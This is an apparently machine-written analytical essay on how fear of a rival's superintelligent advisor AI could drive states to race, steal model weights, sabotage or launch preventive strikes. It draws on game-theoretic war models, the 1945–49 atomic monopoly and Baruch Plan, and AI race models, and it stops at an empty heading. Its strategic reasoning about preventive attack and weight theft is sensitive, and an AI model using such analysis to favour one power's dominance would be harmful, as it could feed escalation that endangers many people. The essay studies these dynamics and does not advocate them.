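# How the Prospect of a Rival's Superintelligent Advisor Creates Pressure to Race, Steal, Sabotage or Strike

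## Why a rival's future advisor is a reason to act now

A superintelligent advisor is a hypothetical AI system that only answers questions, but does so far better than the best human experts, on weapons design, codebreaking, strategy or scientific research. People decide what to do with the answers. Several American companies say they mean to build AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual work, and developers in other countries want the same. A government that expects a rival to succeed first must decide whether to act while it still can, a choice that governments faced with growing powers long before computers existed. It might hurry to build its own system, steal the rival's, sabotage it or, at the extreme, bomb the buildings that house it. Firms face a milder version of this choice, since they can race and steal but are subject to courts and police.

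Political scientists have studied this situation for decades as preventive war, and writers on AI have recently borrowed their tools. Nearly all of the writers on AI discuss superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks), and they usually mean systems that can act on their own. Applying their arguments to a machine that only answers questions is always an inference, so each argument has to be checked separately.

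### Oracles and decisive advantages

An older name for an advisor is an oracle. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines an oracle AI as one that acts on the world only by answering questions. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes the oracle from the "genie", which carries out one command and waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which pursues broad goals on its own. The oracle seemed safer because a machine that can only talk is easier to contain. But Bostrom also saw that an oracle that worked perfectly would give its operator immense power, and possibly a decisive strategic advantage. A neighbouring state that fears the operator is therefore no safer when the machine is contained.

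A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that AI can deliver one, because the holder would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack below the level it would find disastrous, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. But they argue that fear of such an advantage may be enough to tempt a rival into preventive conflict. Karl Mueller makes a similar point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), arguing that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real state.

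An advisor that only answers questions could still frighten a rival. Patell and Guest list "wonder weapons", devastating cyberattacks and very well designed influence operations among the routes to dominance. Much of the difficulty in all three is design, which an advisor could supply. People would still have to build the weapon or launch the attack, so an advisor would be slower than a system that acts on its own, and that delay matters a good deal.

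### Preventive and preemptive attack

A state launches a preventive attack to avoid facing a stronger rival later, and a preemptive attack because it thinks the rival is about to attack. Journalists and even specialists often use the terms interchangeably. For example, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one state develops superintelligence, but by these definitions such a war would mostly be preventive.

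*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates preemption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers mutual peace to an open gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeating the game does not help, because whoever is shot first may not survive to retaliate. Between states, the problem cannot be solved when striking first rather than second raises the chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a fraction of the prize's value.

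Fearon doubts that this extreme case has ever caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held strong views about the value of moving first, he finds no one reasoning that way. Preventive motives seem to him more common and more important, and he cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's verdict that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Acting before a rival gets a superintelligent advisor would also be preventive, since the rival can't be about to attack with something it doesn't yet have. Preemption would become a motive only later, for example if a spy learned that the advisor had produced a workable plan for a disarming strike and that forces were moving.

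### The promise nobody can keep

Both sides lose something by going to war, so it is puzzling that rational leaders sometimes fight instead of settling. Suppose two equally strong states quarrel over something worth 10, and each would lose 1 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 4 to each on average, while an even split is worth 5. If the odds were different, the right split would change too, but there is always some split that both prefer to fighting.

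Fearon finds two answers convincing. Leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, along with good reasons to lie about it. Or they face a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because one of them could not be held to it once it grew stronger. (He also considers prizes that nobody can divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, later argued that these cases are commitment problems in disguise, since two states could always toss a coin for the prize if they trusted each other to honour the toss.)

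The second answer is the one that applies here. A state about to gain a superintelligent advisor would gladly promise moderation to avoid an attack today, and its rival would gladly accept. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know the promise would be worthless once the rising state dominates.

None of this requires malice. In Fearon's account, each side understands the other's motives perfectly, and the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it expects no invasion. His examples are Russia before 1914, whose growing army would have let it press harder in the Balkans whether or not it ever meant to attack Austria, and Iraq in 1990, which was never going to invade the United States but might have gained power over the oil market. Similarly, a state developing a superintelligent advisor may not calm its rival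 by showing peaceful intentions, because the rival may believe them and still expect to lose every negotiation from then on.

To avoid war, a state that is weak now but growing stronger must buy off its stronger rival. It can hand over everything at stake this year, but for later years it can credibly promise only what it could not win by fighting, because it would take back anything more. Powell showed that war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus saved by not fighting. For example, if two very patient states face a shift of 40 percentage points in the chance of winning, and war would destroy a fixed fraction of everything they are dividing, then under this condition they fight unless that fraction is more than two sevenths, about 29 percent.

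### A worked example

A simplified version of Fearon's model makes the reasoning concrete. Two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, and each values next year's prize at a fraction *d* of this year's. With *d* = 0.9 the prize for all time is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The declining state would win a war now with chance *p1*, and a war next year or later with chance *p2*. The winner keeps the prize for good, and the war costs the declining state *c*. It attacks if

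*p1*/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d* × max(0, *p2*/(1 − *d*) − *c*).

The left side is the value of fighting today. On the right, the 1 is the whole of this year's prize, the most the rising state could hand over as a bribe. The rest is what the declining state can expect afterwards, when its rival will leave it exactly what it could get by fighting and no more. That amount cannot fall below zero, since a state can decline a hopeless war and nobody can take more than everything. (Fearon's printed inequality has no such floor. For a very costly war it can therefore give a different answer.)

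With *p1* = 0.5 throughout, three cases come out as follows.

| Case | *p2* | *c* | Attack now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, cheap war | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Large shift, costly war | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Small shift, cheap war | 0.45 | 1 | 4 | 4.15 |

In the first case the declining state attacks even though its rival offers it the entire prize for a year. Raising the cost of war reverses the choice, and with these numbers the turning point is *c* = 4, or four years' worth of the prize. Fearon has since argued, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that nuclear weapons will keep that cost high even in a world with AGI. The declining state also has no reason to attack if the shift in power is small. With *c* = 1, its later chance of winning has to fall below about 0.43 before attacking becomes the better choice.

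In an uncertain version of this example, the rival gets the advisor with probability *q*, which lowers *p2* to 0.1. Otherwise *p2* stays at 0.5. With *c* = 1, waiting is worth 1 if the advisor arrives and 4.6 if it does not, so its average value is 4.6 − 3.6*q*. Attacking is worth 4 either way, so it is the better choice once *q* exceeds one in six.

That threshold is low. A leader who sees a 50% chance that such an advisor is possible, and a 50% chance that the rival would get it first if it is, already puts the rival's overall chance of getting it first at 25%.

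The threshold also depends heavily on who sets the terms later. The figure of one in six rests on Fearon's assumption that the rising state will squeeze its rival down to the bare value of fighting. Powell instead considers the most that the rising state could credibly promise. If the rising state would also lose 1 from war, then waiting is worth 2.8 rather than 1 if the shift is certain, and the threshold for attack rises from one in six to two in three. Neither number should be read as a forecast, since both come from a simple model with only two players, a winner who keeps everything forever, and no option between peace and all-out war. Under either assumption, though, a bigger or likelier shift favours attack, and greater losses from war favour waiting.

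### When the rival can hide what it is building

The toy model also treats *q* as outside anyone's control. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro object that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to arm, which it could also decide against. If its rival can see that decision, the threat of preventive war should deter the state from arming, and peace holds. War becomes a risk when a state can arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact.

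With the numbers above, two equal states that split the prize evenly get 5 each. If one starts building an advisor in plain view and the other attacks, the builder gets 5 − 1 = 4, so it does better not to start. If it builds unseen, it gets 0.5 this year and the whole prize from next year on, for a total worth 9.5 today. Building in secret is therefore tempting unless the chance of being caught in time is above about 82 percent.

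The rival can make the same calculation. It may therefore strike without proof, and sometimes it will strike a state that was building nothing. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. They also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to be fought against states that were not arming. The risk of such a mistaken strike over an advisor therefore depends heavily on what outsiders can see.

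### What is different about an advisor

Outsiders can see very little of how a rival uses its advisor. A missile programme needs test flights and uranium enrichment needs large plants, both of which outsiders can detect. They may well notice the data centre that runs an advisor, but it looks the same whether the staff are asking about crop yields or submarine detection.

Events in late 2026 give some idea of how this happens. On 30 November the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, for the news site The Record, that an internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude had found the results. One paper describes a quantum attack on the standards, and the other three support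 the security of lattice systems. The attack is far from practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that it would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), wrote on 3 December that it "remains confident" in the standards.

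The timing matters more here than the mathematics. Anthropic gave the results to several of the panel's members on 16 November, two weeks before it published them. Until then the public had only rumours, including false claims that RSA, a widely used cipher, had been broken. Anthropic could have kept the papers secret, leaving outsiders with only the rumours.

A second set of findings did stay secret. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting cryptography "currently in use", but did not say which, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had learned of the matter from its American partner through classified channels. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed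 that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects specialists' reactions to the silence. The head of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, said it had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are affected. The maintainer of a well-known cryptography library guessed from the US National Security Agency's (NSA) guidance that there is an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. A former NSA official said everyone was reading too much into it. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has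 shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at future findings.

If American experts are guessing, foreign intelligence services may be guessing too, and a cautious service will tend to assume the worst. It might see little difference between a government with first claim on what the models find and a government with an advisor. This is an inference, and parts of the episode point against it. The companies reported the weaknesses so that defenders could act, whereas a state that wanted to exploit them would have kept quiet, and the agencies see no immediate and widespread threat. Two companies also made their discoveries independently, which suggests that a lead in this kind of discovery may not last long.

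Advice on a new weapon has to become drawings, then machine tools, then factories. This delay works against the effect of secrecy, because Powell's condition depends on how much power shifts in each period. In the worked example with *c* = 1, no deal can prevent an attack if the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 all at once. If it falls in eight yearly steps of 0.05 instead, the rising state can make an offer every year that is at least as good for the declining state as attacking. To do so, it must hand over 85 percent of the prize in the first year and about half in the last.

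A delay also lets the declining state wait and see. Suppose the rival's advisor is certain to arrive, but its advice needs a year to change the military odds. The declining state can keep its half of the prize for that year and attack afterwards at the same odds, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1, slightly more than the 4 it gets by attacking today. It still attacks in the end if nothing else changes, but it has gained a year to find out whether its fears are right. The delay varies by subject. Advice on building a better fighter aircraft might take a decade to have an effect. Advice on breaking a cipher could help within days because nothing has to be manufactured. It could also expose old messages, since the National Security Agency says that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later.

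Waiting only makes sense if an attack would still work later, and an advisor, unlike a bomb factory, can be copied. A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough suitable chips can run it. There may be one data centre to hit before training ends, but a week afterwards there may be copies at a dozen secure sites, and destroying the original building would achieve little. In the example with a large shift and *c* = 1, an attack is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above one in five, so it stops being worthwhile once copying pushes the chance below that. A state that expects this has a reason to attack before training ends, on weaker evidence than it would like.

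Because the advisor can be copied, states also have alternatives to attack that they lack with territory and factories. The rival can steal the file instead of bombing the building, or the owner could even give the rival a copy. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by handing over some of the sources of its new strength, because doing so can spare it an attack, and he interprets the old European custom of territorial "compensation" this way. Unlike a king who gave up a province, a state that gives away a copy of its advisor still has the advisor, though it loses its lead.

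## The American atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan, 1945–1949

From August 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Soviet leaders feared that it would use this lead against them, in negotiations if not in war, and they responded by racing and stealing. Some Americans and Britons wanted to exploit the monopoly while it lasted, by attacking the Soviet Union or threatening to. The American government offered instead to place the technology under an international authority, but the offer failed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) warns that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

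In a race to build a superintelligent advisor, the lagging state is tempted to strike first. In the 1940s the Soviet Union lagged but had no means of attacking American laboratories, so the United States was tempted instead. It was the declining power in Fearon's sense, because its advantage would shrink as soon as the Soviet Union had bombs too.

### The Soviet crash programme

Stalin had run a small atomic project during the war. He turned it into a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before the Americans presented the Baruch Plan. The historian David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gains from its monopoly.

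The Soviet programme had help from spies, above all Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain and then joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. In June 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans would drop on Nagasaki two months later. The hard part of the bomb was implosion, in which a shell of ordinary explosive squeezes a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Soviet designers could start from a design that worked, and the bomb they tested in August 1949 was close to a copy. Fuchs also passed on figures for American production of uranium and plutonium, which Soviet analysts could use to estimate how many bombs the United States could make.

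But Fuchs could not give the Soviets any plutonium. Their engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and learn to separate the plutonium, which took most of the four years. Historians commonly estimate that the spies saved them one or two years.

### Calls for an ultimatum or a first strike

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell opposed most wars, but in an essay of October 1945 he proposed an American-led confederation with a monopoly of force, which the Soviet Union would be pressed to join. If it still refused after time for reflection, he thought, war would be justified and a pretext would be easy to find. In a letter of May 1948, quoted in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852*, he wrote that he had urged countries to "threaten Russia with war" unless it accepted inspection. He did not expect the Russians to yield without a war, and he thought one would be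 worth fighting despite the harm it would do.

Scholars still argue over whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994) distinguishes a call to attack now from a call to attack unless the other side accepts controls. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell made only the conditional call, and made it to prevent a war. But when a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied that it was "entirely true", according to The Spectator (1996). Blitz attributes such statements to later confusion. The distinction is fair for 1945, when Russell thought the Soviet Union might well give way. It is much weaker for 1948, when he expected the threat to fail and was willing to carry it out.

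The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the implosion design at Los Alamos, favored attacking the Soviet Union without an ultimatum. *Life* magazine's obituary of him, Blair (1957), *Passing of a Great Mind*, quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He thought war was inevitable, in which case waiting would only give the Soviets time to arm.

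Several American officers reasoned in the same way. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces the idea to theories of air power, which held that if nobody can stop a bomber fleet in the air, the only defence is to destroy it on the ground. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini wanted the country to redefine aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked these passages for President Truman's attention and told him the decision was political. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview, and the Air Force removed him from his post. That summer the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, spoke publicly of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

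### Why Washington refused

Truman never adopted the idea of preventive war. In his memoirs he wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace". *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study the Pentagon has released, says Americans' moral aversion to starting wars was probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its atomic monopoly.

The military case was also weak. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. In 1949 a military committee studied an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. Gentile reports that it expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but not to break the population's will, and that it thought the attack might unite the country against the United States. Meanwhile the Red Army could march into Western Europe, which Time's *Background For War* (1950) judged would be worth more to Stalin than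 everything the Americans could bomb.

American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. This mistake probably helped keep the peace, since in the previous section's worked example a distant shift in power gives less reason to attack now than an imminent one.

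The fullest official argument against preventive war dates from April 1950, after the monopoly had ended. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper for Truman, is remembered as a call for massive rearmament, but it also considered and rejected "a deliberate decision to go to war." It predicted that an atomic attack would do great damage without making the Soviet government surrender. Soviet forces would then probably overrun most of Europe and Asia, and a long war would follow. A surprise attack would also be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and would seem unjust to so many people abroad that a decent international order would be hard to build afterwards. *NSC 68* therefore rejected preventive war and allowed only preemption, an attack in response to a blow that was on its way or about to fall.

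They also rejected Russell's alternative, noting that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to extract agreements. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, began as a hawk but had already turned to cooperation in 1945, once he saw that the unspoken threat of the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets.

It is hard to say how much the moral argument mattered on its own, because no president had to choose between his scruples and a plan that promised certain victory with few losses. *NSC 68* gave the argument great weight, but had already concluded that an attack would not win the war quickly.

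### The offer to share control

Byrnes and his British and Soviet counterparts agreed in December 1945 to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare an American proposal, Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The committee relied on consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, and finished its report in March 1946.

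The Acheson–Lilienthal report held that inspection alone would not be enough, because if countries could lawfully run uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each owner intended. The report therefore proposed giving all dangerous activities to an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the mines, refine the uranium and run the plants. Countries could keep power stations and research reactors under licence. Anyone other than the Authority who ran a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for.

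The consultants also planned for the system's collapse. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that if governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would be far ahead. The United States would transfer its bombs and factories in phases, but would not stop making bombs before the authority existed.

Truman's delegate to the commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, revised the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946. He left more of the mining and refining to private industry and made punishment for violations central. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers can veto sanctions. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that time would be short, because a country might need several years to make a bomb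 starting from nothing, but twelve months or less if it seized one of the authority's plants.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Baruch's version began with a survey of Soviet resources, at a stage when the United States would have revealed little in return. The Americans could therefore have abandoned the plan halfway and lost almost nothing, an option they call a "hidden U.S. veto".

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal to ban the bomb outright. The *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946) would have required states to destroy existing atomic weapons within three months and to punish violations under their own laws. It would have left the Security Council veto in place. In July Gromyko told a private meeting that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to the N.Z. Press Association's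 *Atomic Energy Control*.

The Soviet position then softened slightly. In October one of the delegation's scientific advisers warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where he would still have had a veto.

On 30 December 1946, the commission voted 10–0 for a report containing Baruch's main demands, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Peter Kihss's dispatch of that day, reprinted in *1946*). The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The talks continued into 1948 without result.

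The dispute over the veto took up much of the negotiation. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, since the only real sanction against a state building bombs was the threat of war, which other states could make without a vote.

### Who disarms first

The more serious dispute was about sequence. Baruch wanted a working system of control before the United States gave up its bombs, while Gromyko wanted a ban first and the details of control afterwards. They agreed that control would take a long time to organise. Baruch took this as a reason for the United States to give up its bombs last, but Gromyko argued that a ban could not wait, and complained that "eight months have been lost" in a speech of 14 February 1947 recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947).

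This is a commitment problem, and a small example shows why neither order could solve it. Suppose each government values working international control at 5, an arms race at 0, being the only side with bombs at 8, and being the only side without them at −10. Once the first government has acted, the second gains more by cheating (8) than by keeping its word (5). The first government foresees this and refuses to act, because it prefers an arms race (0) to being the only side without bombs (−10). Both end up with 0 although both would have preferred 5, and the result is the same whichever government has to act first.

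Each side feared that the other's proposed sequence would leave it vulnerable. Under Gromyko's sequence, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs while the Soviet Union could still build its own in secret. The Americans had also sent most of their army home, and OSTI's *international control*, a history by the US Department of Energy, says they saw the bomb as their protection against Soviet troops in Europe. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviets would have opened their mines and plants while the Americans kept their bombs, perhaps showing American planners where to aim them.

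Baruch's demand for punishment makes sense because, in the example, a penalty of more than 3 would make honesty the better choice if it were certain. But if the cheat is the only country with atomic bombs, punishing it means going to war, which the others may not dare to do. Spreading the plants around the world was a cleverer remedy, because if rivals could seize plants of their own, a cheat would gain less and an honest country would lose less. But this would have helped only once the plants existed, and the United States would have had bombs and experience long before then.

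Negotiators often try to solve such problems by dividing a deal into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. An American plan of November 1945 began with an exchange of scientific information, went on to inspection and ended with the conversion of the bombs to peaceful uses. Baruch also proposed stages, but the concession that mattered most to the Soviets still came last. In 1948 the Soviet delegation said it would accept a ban and controls that took effect at the same time. That would still have left a gap between disarmament and effective inspection, because a country can dismantle its bombs in weeks, while an inspectorate takes years to become effective.

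*NSC 68* identified another sequencing problem. Eliminating atomic weapons first would weaken the United States more than the Soviet Union, which had the larger army. It therefore favored simultaneous agreements on conventional forces, and perhaps a wider political settlement. It also stated that effectively eliminating atomic weapons would be to America's long-term advantage, but it identified no safe way to do so.

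### Whether any offer could have succeeded

The example assumes that both governments preferred international control to an arms race. Historians disagree about whether either did. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They conclude that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of agreement and both governments were negotiating for propaganda, with the Soviet Union also hoping to learn about the American programme.

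Baruch's sincerity is in dispute. The historian Shane Maddock treats his plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study from the 1970s, calls it "an early, serious attempt" at control. Zaidi and Dafoe mention more ordinary motives for his changes, such as protecting the United States if the Soviets broke their word and wanting to be seen as more than a messenger for Acheson and Lilienthal. Zaidi and Dafoe have little doubt that the men who wrote the original report believed in it.

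Holloway warns that Stalin's close attention to the talks does not show that he thought agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. The recollection is late and comes from a man who had defended the Soviet position, but it fits the date of the crash programme.

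A better chance may have come in 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the project and start talks on control before the bomb existed. They refused. Stalin learned of the project from his spies instead, which is unlikely to have increased his trust. An early approach would have had a clear advantage because the Americans did not yet have any bombs to give up. But nobody can show that Stalin would have accepted inspectors even then.

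There is strong evidence that the Baruch Plan had little chance of success in 1946. Stalin was already building a bomb, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would make the first irreversible concession. Greater sincerity would not have been enough, because each side also needed to know what the other would do once the other had the advantage.

### How an advisor would differ

American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test within days, and Truman announced the test in September 1949. The Soviet bomb came four years earlier than the Americans had estimated, but they at least knew when their monopoly had ended. A superintelligent advisor needs no visible test, so a state that had such an advisor might not know whether its rival had one too.

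The Soviet Union had to build an industry before it could make much use of Fuchs's information, but a thief who already had the chips could use a copied advisor almost at once. Baruch's twelve months of warning might shrink to days. A ban would also be harder to trust, because inspectors who know how many bombs a country has can check that it dismantles them all, but they could not be sure they knew about every copy of an advisor.

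It is also unclear when a latecomer in AI would have caught up. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, and that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. The Soviet Union could become much safer without matching every American bomb, but the owner of a slightly worse AI advisor might still fear the better one.

Truman's government owned the bombs and plants it offered to give up, but today private companies develop most advanced AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep pushing the science forward whatever governments do. A president who wanted to make an offer like Baruch's would first need control over the companies' models, and would then have to convince the rival that no company had kept a copy.

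## Racing: two models of why rivals cut corners

The Soviet Union answered the American atomic monopoly with a crash programme, and a state that fears a rival's superintelligent advisor could do the same. Racing is less violent than bombing, but a team in a hurry may skip safety work, and an accident with a very powerful AI might hurt everyone. In two mathematical models of such races, close rivals run risks that none would run alone, but the prospect of a worse disaster makes them more careful in only one of the models.

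### How a team trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for all the teams.

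A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins. At *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is roughly how a government might feel if it expected the rival to dominate it. The maximum ability, *μ*, determines how much ability matters. When *μ* is small, the teams are almost equally able, so one can overtake another by dropping a few precautions.

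Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/*μ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Gain and cost balance at

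*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, both choose *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time and there would be no disasters, but either could gain by taking slightly fewer precautions. With five teams the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, because each team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by taking a risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger in this example, because the gain from beating the rival no longer outweighs the added risk.

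### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | *e* | *μ* | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
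| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows it is weak also knows it is unlikely to win without taking risks, so it drops most of its precautions. If all the teams are weak, the winner will be a team that has done this.

When everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must go below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. The runner-up stops trying to overtake when these are equal, which happens at *s* = Δ/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.6 ahead can therefore keep a safety level of 0.6 without being overtaken, while a leader that is 0.1 ahead can keep only 0.1.

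Learning about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. In the last row of the table, it raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent. With private knowledge, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, but with public knowledge it is enough for the top two to be close. In the third row, with less enmity and less difference in skill, public knowledge lowers the risk. In one case, adding teams also lowers the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

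Making AI programmes more open should make a preventive attack less likely, as Debs and Monteiro's work implies, but it may also lead rivals to race harder if they discover that they are nearly level.

### A disaster that cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts from a different decision. Two states are each able to deploy AGI, and each must decide whether to go first. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, *D* the damage that each state suffers if it is not, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The payoffs are then

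Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

Both lines contain the same term for disaster, (1 − π)*D*, so it drops out when the state compares leading with following. A state that waits while its rival deploys is no safer, since a runaway AI would harm it wherever the AI was built. With no share for the loser, π = 0.8, *V* = 100, *I* = 10 and *D* = 500, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 100, so leading is better by 70. If *D* is 1,000, the expected losses rise to 130 and 200, and leading is still better by 70.

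In this example, a state that expects its rival to deploy will deploy first whenever *V* is above 12.5, whatever the size of the disaster. A state with no rival would deploy only if it expected to gain, which requires *V* to be above 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where each state deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. If *D* doubles, the upper limit rises to 262.5 while the lower limit stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the region.

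Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's race, where a state that holds back still suffers if its rival has an accident. When both sides can retaliate after a first strike, a state that holds its fire keeps the peace and loses nothing, so it has more reason not to start a war when the war would be more destructive.

Fear of disaster can speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium". If a state believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 but its rival's only with probability 0.7, following now means a loss of 150, and the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 120. The motive grows with *D*, so the people most afraid of a disaster have the most reason to hurry. Both sides can believe that their own AGI would be safer, although at most one of them is right.

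In the older model, a worse disaster makes teams more careful. Suppose a team values winning at 100, losing at 0 and a disaster at −100. Then *e* is 0.5, because the gap between winning and losing is half the gap between winning and a disaster. If the team values a disaster at −900 instead, *e* falls to 0.1. With two ignorant teams and *μ* = 0.5, this change lowers the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero.

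In Armstrong's model, teams choose how much risk to take, whereas the states in Tan's model choose only whether to go first and face the same risk whoever does. Armstrong's assumption fits the years of development, when a team can still add precautions, while Tan's fits the end of the race, when two systems are nearly ready and neither side has time to make its own much safer. Fear of disaster may therefore restrain rivals for most of a race but not at the end, when the danger is greatest.

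### Sharing the prize and watching the rival

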